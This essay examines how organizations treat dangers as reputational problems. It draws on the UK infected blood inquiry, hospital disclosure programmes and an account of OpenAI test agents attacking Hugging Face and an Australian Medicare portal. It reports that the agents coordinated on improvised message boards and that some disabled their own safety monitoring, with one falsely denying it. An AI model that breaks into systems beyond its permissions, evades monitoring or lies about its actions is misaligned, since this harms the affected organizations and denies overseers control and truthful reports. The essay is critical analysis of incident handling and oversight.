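OpenAI then gave only partial answers. It promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune (2026). Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency". He wanted the details of the attack released for others to study and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.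 Before the final report, OpenAI presented some findings at a security conference on 5 August, including that agents had been using improvised message boards since May.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers into the live investigation, though no law required it to. Two were from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. This went further than the access OpenAI had already given METR that year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had given METR access to some of their most capable internal models for a report that documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

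The investigators published their terms along with their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records they read were from the last week. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning. Many were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them, though they thought these agents were often unreliable.

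The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded:

- the earlier incidents in training, from May onwards;
- the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour;
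- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies worked.

The dates included 27 June, when staff let the test continue, and 7 July, when they restarted it. The outside investigators examined the agents' actions in great detail, but safeguards and OpenAI's own response were out of scope, so they could not assess either decision and did not examine how managers had handled the warnings.

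OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the work. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased some of the others.

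The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing and had an interest in good relations with OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that METR's work depends on such relationships, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Power's auditors also had to consider how an honest report would affect their own position. The disclosure makes the report easier to trust, but it also shows the weakness of an inquiry that depends on an invitation. Some critics said that developers should give investigators the access and editorial independence that American air accident investigators have, and that the law should compel developers that refuse.

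The comparison with Second Sight mostly favours OpenAI. The researchers were due to stay for two days and had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. It also let them publish embarrassing findings, including that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages there and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The Post Office withheld the files its investigators most wanted and then ended their contract. But Second Sight wanted evidence of what the Post Office's lawyers had known, and the researchers at OpenAI had agreed in advance not to ask the equivalent question.

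### What OpenAI's own report left out

OpenAI's report was the obvious place to explain the decisions that the outsiders could not examine. It includes the alert of 27 June and the advice not to stop the test, both of which OpenAI could have left out. The company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". But it did not explain why the on-call staff judged as they did, who approved the restart on 7 July or whether anyone objected. OpenAI wrote that the report was about technical lessons and that it was reviewing its response to such incidents separately.

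Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), found OpenAI's report short of self-reflection, "especially about decision making and safety culture", and was much more impressed by the outsiders' report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had omitted its instructions to the agents and included no code, whereas Hugging Face had published code and other evidence from its systems four weeks earlier. Omitting the instructions mattered less because they were among the seven questions the outside researchers could address, but nobody outside OpenAI supplied the missing information about its decisions.

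OpenAI also described outside counsel as key partners in its response, and said that some of its technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were working to assist counsel. Companies often arrange breach responses this way, partly because it may let them claim privilege over what the experts write. This is a reasonable precaution for a company that could face lawsuits, but the public may never see the experts' full findings.

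As part of its planned changes, OpenAI is setting out which behaviours staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who has the authority to pause a test or arrange for affected parties to be told. Since it needed to write these rules in August, part of the problem in June was probably that it had no clear ones.

### Image, inexperience or workload

OpenAI handled notice very differently in the two incidents.

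| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI linked it to its own models | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told those affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Those affected already knew of a break-in | Yes | No |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the Australian government |

This is how a company concerned mainly with its reputation would behave. It would hurry to tell Hugging Face, which had already announced a break-in and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, and so would probably have identified the culprit soon. It could take its time with Services Australia, which had noticed nothing.

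But a company concerned mainly with harm might have done the same, so the dates alone don't show which explanation is right. The attack on Hugging Face was recent and had reached the systems that run its service, and the two companies needed each other's evidence to contain it. The Medicare breach was almost two months old when OpenAI found it, and it exposed statistics that the government described as not particularly sensitive.

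OpenAI's search of its past runs is harder to explain as an attempt to protect its image. Kwon agreed with the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have become known if the company had not reported it. OpenAI could have limited its review to Hugging Face, but it extended the search back to November 2025. By early October, it had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. It said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day.

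The company also published cases that few people would otherwise have heard about. In September it introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, and Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases by 16 October. A few days later OpenAI described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company that discloses a failure it cannot explain cannot offer the usual reassurance that it has fixed the cause. Disclosure may still help OpenAI's reputation in the long run, especially if it expects the cases to leak, but the affected organizations learn what happened whether or not it does.

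Workload probably explains part of the delay in Australia. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had many organizations to notify, each of which needed an accurate account. The choice of a public tip-off address looks more like inexperience. Security researchers normally use such addresses, and the person who sent the email may have followed that custom. But OpenAI had better contacts. Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier that September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny. It is not publicly known whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

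The limits on the outside inquiry point most towards image protection. OpenAI had good security reasons to withhold details of its systems and commercial reasons to protect its models' reasoning, but these don't explain why independent investigators could not ask who had seen the warnings and what they had decided. The company may have thought that six days were too few for such questions, or that staff would speak more freely to colleagues. It may also have preferred a report about surprising agents to one about its managers. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the separate review of its response or letting outsiders check it.

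OpenAI could also help settle why Services Australia waited so long for notice. For each of the 100 or more organizations, it could publish the date it found the incident, the date it gave notice, and a rating of the harm, without naming the organization. If OpenAI timed its notices to protect its image, the records should show that organizations likely to discover a breach themselves heard sooner than others that had suffered similar harm. If the timing depended on workload, the records should show that OpenAI notified organizations in the order it found the incidents, with serious cases moved to the front.

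Anthropic could publish the same dates. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems, so it never had to prove this there. But its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and it must know how long it took to tell those organizations. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which could replace such assurances with a legal deadline.

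## What is lost when the image is protected first

When the pressure cooker company handles a worn lock as a press problem, the lock stays on the cooker. The company also loses its estimate of how many lids will fly off and how badly they will burn people, because nobody needs that number for a press statement. It loses months in which it could have changed the locks. People scalded in someone else's kitchen, who have no receipt and don't know whom to write to, drop out of the discussion. The engineers who design the next model don't learn why the last one failed. If the company later has to tell owners to stop using their cookers at once, those who remember its earlier assurances may not believe it.

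### Why early warnings go first

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of mining waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Turner developed the work into a book, *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

In Barry Turner's model, an organization starts with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions based on them. During the "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs pile up, but people overlook or misread them. Eventually an incident brings the hidden problems together and the disaster begins. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs. At Aberfan, the people responsible knew that mining was dangerous but believed the waste heaps were not. A council engineer had written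 to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school three years before the disaster.

The review *Barry Turner* lists several reasons Turner gave for why people miss warning signals. They may hold fixed beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or let a "decoy" problem distract them from a bigger one. The information may also be scattered among many people, the safety rules may be out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

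Scattered information matters a great deal at the start, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the cooker's locks are faulty, and that a complaint about a loose lid is five times as likely if they are. The chance of a fault rises to about 5 percent after one complaint and about 56 percent after three independent complaints. A clerk who sees one complaint can reasonably file it away. If three clerks see one each, all three may do the same, and nobody learns that the locks are probably faulty.

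A company worried about its image is even more likely to miss the pattern. Its communications staff want to know whether a complaint could reach the newspapers. A complaint about one loose lid couldn't, so they have no reason to record it where a colleague could add it to the others. A badly burned child would get everybody's attention, whether they cared about safety or publicity. The company therefore misses the early, ambiguous warnings, which come when changing the locks would prevent the most burns.

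Turner's model doesn't depend on image, and disasters can incubate in organizations that never think about theirs. Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, pointed out a gap in the model's evidence. Accident investigators study only the systems that failed, so they can't tell how many organizations had the same unnoticed problems but no disaster.

### "The best treatment available"

From the 1970s, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) treated many people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, with concentrates made from the pooled plasma of many donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders, including some 380 children, caught HIV, and three-quarters of those infected have died. Transfusions infected between 80 and 100 more people with HIV and about 26,800 with hepatitis C. These estimates come from the Infected Blood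 Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), which attributes more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue. The inquiry's chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, concluded that the NHS and the government could have avoided most of this harm.

In November 1989, when haemophilia patients with HIV were suing the government, the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told an MP that the patients "had been given the best treatment available on the then current medical advice". She had been briefed that settling the case could make the NHS liable for any treatment that later turned out to be wrong. The Infected Blood Inquiry traced the claim about best treatment to an official's submission that June, but could not establish what facts, if any, it was based on. The inquiry found no advice to that effect from the Chief Medical Officer.

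The claim became a "line to take", a standard answer that officials write for ministers. By 1994 they were using it about haemophilia patients with hepatitis C. In January 1995 they extended it to people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, although the original argument concerned a treatment for haemophilia. Ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it. It remained in use after the government changed in 1997, and officials were still recommending it in June 2009.

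Anyone making so sweeping a claim needed to check several facts to support it. Some patients could have had cryoprecipitate, an older treatment, instead of concentrates. Many had never heard about the risks. The blood services had collected blood in prisons. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had weighed these facts before writing the claim or in the twenty years after.

### How a defence became a belief

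An official wrote the sentence to resist a claim for money, and ministers repeated it in letters and in Parliament. Their statements then went into the files as the government's position, and the next official found them there. John Horam, a health minister in the 1990s, told the inquiry he had assumed that officials had investigated before assuring him it was true. In September 2006 a communications official found a similar line on the department's computer system and wrote that it "looks OK to use". Rowena Jecock, a former official, said such lines became "almost hard wired into your mindset".

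A second official line is a better test of what officials knew, because a court had contradicted it. Britain began screening donated blood for hepatitis C in September 1991, although tests had existed since 1989. In March 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the blood service should have started sooner. An official advised a health minister not to dispute the finding that screening should have begun by 1 March 1990. But by January 2004 ministers' briefings claimed that screening "could not have been implemented before this time". Carol Grayson, a campaigner, had already written to a government spokeswoman in the House of Lords to correct a similar claim.

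Caroline Flint, who repeated the line as a health minister in 2005 and 2006, told the inquiry she had not known about the judgment. The inquiry concluded that the department must have known the line was untrue. Both can be right, because the judgment was in the department's records but the people using the line read only the briefings. The department could therefore keep issuing a false statement without any individual lying.

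Andy Burnham, a former health secretary, thought that fear of financial exposure explained all the lines, and the inquiry largely agreed. But it also wrote that successive governments were "more concerned about reputational damage than openness and honesty". The two motives would be hard to separate, since admitting fault would have cost the government money and damaged its standing.

### The estimate of the harm

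Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could spread hepatitis, so this danger was never hidden in the way Turner described. The severity of hepatitis C was ambiguous. Doctors called the disease non-A non-B hepatitis before scientists identified the virus in 1988. By the mid-1970s there were signs it could be serious in the long term, but many clinicians assumed it was mild until proven otherwise.

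By 1980 the health department understood that the disease was serious. An early draft of its history of the blood supply recorded this, and that patient safety had been one reason for wanting Britain to produce all its own blood products. Writers and officials removed both points before the department published the history in February 2006. Three months later a minister, Lord Warner, told the House of Lords that doctors had considered hepatitis C a mild infection and that its seriousness had taken 25 years to discover. The government was now describing the danger less accurately than the department had understood it in 1980.

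The inquiry blamed a strong and honestly held bias in the department, which the medical writers picked up. It did not think anyone had set out to rewrite history. That makes the case more worrying, because officials who sincerely believe a defensive account have no reason to look for the facts it omits.

Ministers and officials also lost sight of how likely the harm had been. For years they called the infections "inadvertent", as though nobody could have expected them. A 1995 briefing said that patients had regarded hepatitis as an "acceptable side effect", but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had asked them.

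### Time to prevent it

On 1 May 1983 the *Mail on Sunday* reported that a haemophilia patient in Cardiff had AIDS after treatment with American blood products. The reporter, Susan Douglas, had spoken to a senior scientist there, who begged her not to name him because being named would cause him "major problems". Two leading haemophilia doctors attacked the story. One of them complained to the Press Council, which found the article alarmist.

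Meanwhile, staff at the haemophilia centre at Treloar's, a boarding school for disabled children, had been checking pupils for signs of AIDS since February, but the centre kept giving pupils large amounts of unheated commercial concentrate until November 1984, when it switched to concentrate that had been heated to kill the virus. Of the 122 pupils with haemophilia who attended between 1970 and 1987, about 30 are still alive.

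Concern for image explains only part of that delay. Untreated bleeding is dangerous, and doctors told some patients that it was a greater threat than AIDS. Some pupils had probably caught HIV before anyone could have known. The inquiry found no organized conspiracy behind the attacks on Douglas, but it found a desire to control what patients and the public heard. If patients had heard the warning, they could at least have asked for a different treatment.

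### People who cannot complain

People can't complain about a harm they don't know about. In 1986 a doctor in Edinburgh learned that a patient, who had since died, had caught HIV from a transfusion. He judged the widow's risk to be very small and did not tell her. She found out about eight years later, after meeting him by chance in the hospital. Until then, she could not get tested, protect anyone else or consider claiming compensation.

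The inquiry found that when the government did pay victims, it was responding to intense pressure from the press, the public or Parliament. Haemophilia patients with HIV, who shared specialist clinics and had a national society to campaign for them, were the first to receive money. People who had caught HIV from transfusions had to wait until 1992, and people with hepatitis C until 2003, although those with hepatitis C were by far the largest group. Many of them did not know they were infected, and a woman who had needed blood after childbirth had no obvious way to find others like her. The government did not announce a search for people with hepatitis C until January 1995, more than three years after screening began.

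Medical need partly explains this order, since HIV was then killing people much faster. But it also fits the earlier model of reputational exposure, in which a harm does little damage to an organization's reputation if the victims never trace it back to the organization.

### The ability to learn

At a meeting about the HIV lawsuit in June 1989, somebody asked whether a group of haemophilia centre directors could study what had gone wrong and learn from it. The answer was that directors "needed to spend time on more profitable matters".

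The health department later lost much of the evidence anyone would have needed. Between 1994 and 1998, its records office, on instructions from someone in the department, destroyed files from the committee that had advised on screening blood for hepatitis C. Officials discovered in June 1995 that one volume was missing but did not ask for the others back, although most still existed and stayed in storage for at least two more years.

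In 2000 the department's auditors blamed an inexperienced member of staff, whom they never identified. They had set out to find lessons without assigning blame, and they did not interview everyone who might have known. There is good reason to avoid blame, because *How were patient safety incidents responded to investigated and learned from*, a review of research on the NHS, lists a culture of blame among the barriers to reporting. But unless the auditors found out why someone had ordered the destruction, they could hardly tell how to prevent it from happening again.

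The Infected Blood Inquiry rejected their explanation. It thought it more likely than not that a civil servant had the files destroyed because they dealt with delays in screening. It called this conclusion tentative, could not name the person and ruled out a plot directed from the top.

Governments can learn from a scandal even while they deny fault. When variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, appeared in the 1990s, British authorities acted to protect the blood supply before anyone knew of a case spread by transfusion. The inquiry into the earlier infected blood disaster praised this, but no one had shown it that the precautions came from studying that disaster.

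### Credibility for a true warning

In late 1985 Lesley McEvoy refused a transfusion after childbirth because she was afraid of HIV. A junior doctor promised her heat-treated blood and brought a bag labelled as such. No such blood existed, because heat treatment can be used on concentrates but not on whole blood. She accepted the transfusion and caught hepatitis C. She learned about the lie only while giving evidence to the inquiry. If a hospital later had to warn a patient like her about a real danger, she would have good reason to doubt the warning.

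The government's credibility suffered too. The Haemophilia Society called the 2006 history of the blood supply "a fairly blatant attempt to gloss over" events, and renewed its demand for a public inquiry. The distrust lasted even after the government accepted that it should pay compensation. In July 2025 the inquiry issued further recommendations, including that the compensation authority publish its board minutes and explain its clinical assessments to claimants in writing, according to Haemophilia Scotland's *Additional Report on Compensation Summary of Nine Recommendations* (2025).

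These examples are good evidence of lost trust, but they don't show that patients went on to ignore a true warning, which would be the most dangerous result. Such cases are hard to find because people rarely record why they ignored a warning.

### Whether candour costs more

Organizations often accept these losses because they assume that admitting harm would be expensive. Doctors, for example, choose their words carefully after an error, largely for fear of lawsuits. Since 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals have instead told patients about medical errors and offered compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and Boothman, 2010) tracks the hospitals' claims between 1995 and 2007.

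| | Before | After full implementation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims each month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | 36% |
| Lawsuits each month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | 30% |
| Liability costs (before = 100) | 100 | 41 | 59% |

The figures are uncertain, and the true fall in new claims could be anywhere from 5 to 56 percent. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so they could not show that the programme caused the improvement. The hospitals employed their own doctors and owned their insurer, which made it easier to admit fault and pay promptly. Richard Boothman, one of the researchers, had led the programme. A cautious reading is that candour did not raise the hospitals' costs.

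Later studies mostly support that reading. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that 91 percent of the events in such programmes did not qualify for compensation. When patients qualified, the median payment was $75,000. Only 5 percent of all events led to a claim or lawsuit. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) added the comparison group that the Michigan study lacked. Some hospitals with a programme saw better trends in new claims and legal costs than hospitals without one. Most other measures did not change, and none of the hospitals did worse. But *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) reported three serious flaws in the 2018 study's statistics.

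Evidence from Pennsylvania is less encouraging. *Breaking the Silence* reports that after a 2002 law meant to increase disclosure, the number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, and claims over disclosed errors settled for much more than other claims. The larger settlements may partly reflect more severe injuries. Michigan also offered patients money when it disclosed errors, and a patient who hears about an error but receives no offer still has a reason to sue.

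Some hospitals were candid mainly when they were unlikely to owe compensation. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* found that hospitals handled events well when care had not been poor, but were less consistent about offering compensation when it had. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, wrote that few organizations had developed highly reliable communication-and-resolution programmes.

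It is also unclear whether candour makes patients safer. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that investigators find more hazards when they work for a hospital's safety leader instead of preparing for a lawsuit. That is plausible, but *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviewed 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims and found none that measured patient deaths or illness.

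The hospital results may not apply to harms that victims would never discover. A patient who wakes up after the wrong operation will probably find out, so an early admission may save the hospital a lawsuit. Someone who caught hepatitis C from a transfusion in 1983 might never have connected the two, and telling that person would have created a legal claim where there was none. Candour might well have cost the British government money, at least in the short run. In such cases the argument for candour has to rest on what victims need to know.

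### What attention to reputation can gain

Concern for its reputation also led the British government to help people. It gave more money to haemophilia patients with HIV in late 1989 because a campaign on their behalf was growing fast. Governments had refused a public inquiry for decades, but in 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, announced one four days after six opposition leaders wrote to her demanding it. The government had rarely provided money or made a decision so quickly in response to arguments about patient safety.

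Communications staff can also help to prevent harm. A department that gives one clear answer is easier to follow than one whose ministers contradict each other. The Infected Blood Inquiry accepted that a line to take can be honest, provided that it makes any uncertainty clear.

But the government acted quickly only once the pressure was intense. For most of the years before that, the same concern for its reputation had been a reason to refuse. The government also tended to offer as little as would satisfy its critics, and usually insisted that nobody had done anything wrong. By August 2022, more than 400 infected people had died since the inquiry began, according to a letter from three former health secretaries. Attention to reputation helps most when a harm is already public and the victims need money or a quick decision. It does the most damage earlier, when only a few doctors or officials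 know about the danger and there is still time to change the treatment.

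## Signs that an AI developer is treating danger as an image problem

Few people learn why an AI developer made a particular safety decision. Outsiders get a press statement, and an engineer who reports a danger may not attend the meeting where managers discuss it. Both have to judge from what they can see, and most of that could have an innocent explanation. A communications director who attends a safety meeting may want to keep a danger quiet, or may need to know how soon to warn customers.

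### Two tests for a decision

Someone who took part in a decision can test it in two ways. The secrecy test is to ask whether the decision would change if nobody outside could ever learn of the harm. In the earlier model, this sets q, the chance that anyone traces the harm to the company, to zero and leaves the harm unchanged. The false-alarm test is to ask whether the decision would change if the story broke but no one had been hurt.

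Suppose a developer pays for a fraud filter after reporters find that criminals use its chatbot to write scam messages. If the fraud could have stayed secret forever, only managers who cared about the victims would still pay for the filter, because people would still lose their savings. If the messages turned out to come from a rival's model, those managers would cancel the filter, but managers who cared only about the company's name might still buy it, because customers would still believe the story.

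| Would the company act if the harm stayed secret? | Would it act on a false story? | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The harm |
| No | Yes | The publicity |
| Yes | Yes | Either is enough |
| No | No | Harm that outsiders can see |

A company in the last row does protect people from harms that make the news, so it can look responsible for years.

The false-alarm test works only if the story involves no real danger as well as no harm, so near misses don't qualify. If a model breaks into a hospital's network and happens to damage nothing, no one has been hurt, but a similar break-in at another hospital could cause harm. The secrecy test doesn't work for decisions about informing people, since nobody would draft a warning that could never reach anyone. It is better to ask whether the company would still make the repair if no one would find out.

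People also tend to flatter themselves when they answer hypothetical questions, but real events sometimes come close to the tests. OpenAI reported its breach of the Australian Medicare portal even though the government might never have found out, which counts in its favour on the secrecy test. If a company keeps paying for a remedy after its own staff have disproved the explanation that justified it, it is probably paying for the publicity.

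### What staff, directors, evaluators and the public can see

The table starts with staff, who can see the most, and ends with the public. A risk register is a company's list of dangers and the people responsible for them.

| Who can see it | Sign | Innocent cause | Fact that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly legal and communications staff attend the meeting that decides what to do about a danger | Engineers have already chosen a repair | Whether a dated record shows that choice |
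| Staff | The risk register names nobody who could get hurt | The form has no space for it | Whether the people deciding read a report that does name them |
| Staff | A warning loses priority after an edit | The first draft exaggerated | Whether new evidence prompted the edit |
| Staff | People who raise dangers lose their jobs | They broke a genuine confidentiality rule | Whether the company treats similar breaches for business reasons the same way |
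| Board members | Dangers without press coverage get little money | Nobody knows how to reduce them | Whether managers turned down workable proposals |
| Board members | Work on a fix stops when coverage ends | The fix is finished | Whether anyone still measures the harm, and whether it stayed low |
| Outside evaluators | The company restricts access after a bad finding | The evaluator exposed a security weakness | Whether evaluators with good findings face the same restrictions |
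| Outside evaluators | The company asks for milder conclusions | The draft was unfair | Whether it also corrects errors in its own favour |
| The public | Safety rules change just after bad press | Reporters found a real gap | Whether the company knew of the gap earlier |
| The public | Former staff cannot criticize the company | Both sides settled a lawsuit | Whether the condition applies to everyone who leaves |

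Attendance is easy to record, but it can be misread. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of people joined OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT, many of them with backgrounds in product, sales or marketing. As a company grows this way, such people will attend more meetings of every kind. It matters more whether somebody who understands the danger can refuse to close the item, which nobody could do at the pressure cooker company's third meeting.

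The wording of a risk entry affects which questions later readers ask. One entry might read "AI-assisted fraud: media and regulatory exposure, medium", while another might read "AI-assisted fraud: about 300 victims a month, mostly older people who have never used our product". Six months later, only a reader of the second entry would think to ask whether the number of victims had fallen.

Board members rarely see individual entries, but they can ask for a list of the company's ten worst dangers, ranked by expected harm, with the money spent on each. They can then compare two dangers with similar expected harm, only one of which has been in the news. If the publicized danger gets twenty times as much money, managers should be able to explain why. They may have a good answer, because some dangers are much cheaper to reduce than others. Seeing the proposals that managers rejected would help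 board members check that answer.

Directors could schedule a review six months after press coverage ends to check whether the company has kept a fix in place. A budget cut alone doesn't show that the company has abandoned the fix, since a fraud filter may cost less to run than to build. But if the company has also stopped counting fraud victims, nobody can know whether the filter still works.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

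The table omits high numbers of reported incidents because well-led teams may report more of them. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies teamwork, compared drug errors in eight units of two hospitals. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but the units whose nurses rated their leaders more highly had recorded more. Recorded error rates differed roughly tenfold between units.

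A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed their staff. In some units nurses discussed mistakes freely, while in others they feared punishment. The more open units tended to have more recorded errors, which suggested to Edmondson that the figures partly measured how willing people were to report errors. Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors, so the study doesn't show that the better-led units were safer.

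The same problem could mislead anyone who compares AI developers. Suppose one developer has 40 dangerous incidents in a year and its staff report 30, while another has 100 and its staff report 10. The second would look three times as safe based on those reports. An auditor could correct for this by secretly planting 20 harmless faults in each developer's systems. If staff at the first report 15 of the planted faults, their reporting rate is about 75 percent, so their 30 reports imply about 40 real incidents. If staff at the second report only two, their rate is about 10 percent, so their 10 reports imply about 100. These estimates would be rough, because planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, but they would at least rank the two developers correctly.

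OpenAI has had more incidents it considered alarming than its rivals have, according to Yang (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. Some of the difference may come from OpenAI's unusually broad search of past test runs. But experts also thought some of its cases were among the most troubling, and a broad search can't explain how serious they were.

### How to combine several signs

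One sign is rarely conclusive, but several together can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that managers have recast a danger as a reputational risk. She then finds that its entry in the risk register names nobody who could get hurt. She judges this omission to be twice as likely if managers have recast the danger as if they have not. Her initial odds were 30 to 70, or about 0.43. They double to about 0.86, a probability of 46 percent.

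Next she learns that work on a fix stopped when the press lost interest. She judges this three times as likely if the company is treating the danger as an image problem, so the odds that it is triple to 2.57, a probability of 72 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much more common either sign is in companies that treat dangers this way.

The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent. If the same manager wrote the entry and stopped the work, the second discovery is weaker evidence. Once the director knows about the entry, she might consider the abandoned fix only 1.2 times as likely with recasting as without it, and the probability would rise from 46 to just 51 percent.

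Reassuring facts should also change an observer's estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 72 percent chance that a developer is treating danger as an image problem, then learns that its managers paid to reduce a danger no journalist had heard of. If a developer that treats danger as an image problem is half as likely to do this as one that doesn't, her estimate should fall to 56 percent.

The strength of a sign also depends on which kind of company the observer uses for comparison. A company that treats danger as an image problem may be three times as likely to abandon a fix as a careful company, but only as likely as a company in a hurry to release its next model. In that case, an abandoned fix shows that something is wrong, but not that managers are protecting the company's image.

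### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest sign on record of an AI developer protecting its image came in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who would not sign, said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

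Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. He also said the company had never taken any shares back. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

Companies often agree with a departing employee that neither will criticize the other, usually in return for new money. OpenAI's version applied to people who had no dispute with the company and put at risk pay they had already earned. It covered true statements about dangerous models as well as insults. The agreement could not make any model safer, and it mainly made outsiders less likely to hear about a danger. Altman's account, if correct, suggests that it was aggressive legal drafting rather than a plan to hide particular dangers.

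The next month, current and former staff published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate, and it set up an anonymous hotline for employees. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would see in the letter whatever they already thought about AI safety. A hotline is evidence of good intentions, but the number of calls would be as hard to interpret as the drug error counts in Edmondson's study.

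*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the company, as saying that the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. The New York Times also quoted him as a critic of OpenAI in 2026. He may be right each time, but stories that rely on the same critic are not independent evidence.

### Computing power for safety

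In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working to prevent AI from causing human extinction. The team received about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation summarized by Tech Brew. An OpenAI representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers who worked on existential safety.

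A company can gain approval on the day it pledges computing power to a safety team, as OpenAI did, while outsiders can't see how much the team receives. So the shortfall at OpenAI fits the pattern of treating danger as an image problem quite well. But computing power was scarce across OpenAI as ChatGPT grew, and the company had planned to provide the pledged amount over four years, so the team might have received more later. Internal records of who asked for computing power, who got it and what managers told the team would show whether safety research lost out more than other long-term work.

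Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not match much traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* presents this as his reason for the departure of so many safety researchers. If he sincerely thinks their work is less important than they believe it is, he is not treating a danger he recognizes as an image problem. People who share the researchers' fears may find that no more comforting.

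### The warnings before Hugging Face

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

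This is strong evidence of pressure to release products, because the reporters saw the messages and the executives gave their reason, but it is much weaker evidence of concern for image. Outside security researchers also told the Times that OpenAI at first ignored their reports of weaknesses, including one that let them read employees' internal messages. A company concerned mainly with its image would have been more likely to respond, since the researchers could publish what they had found.

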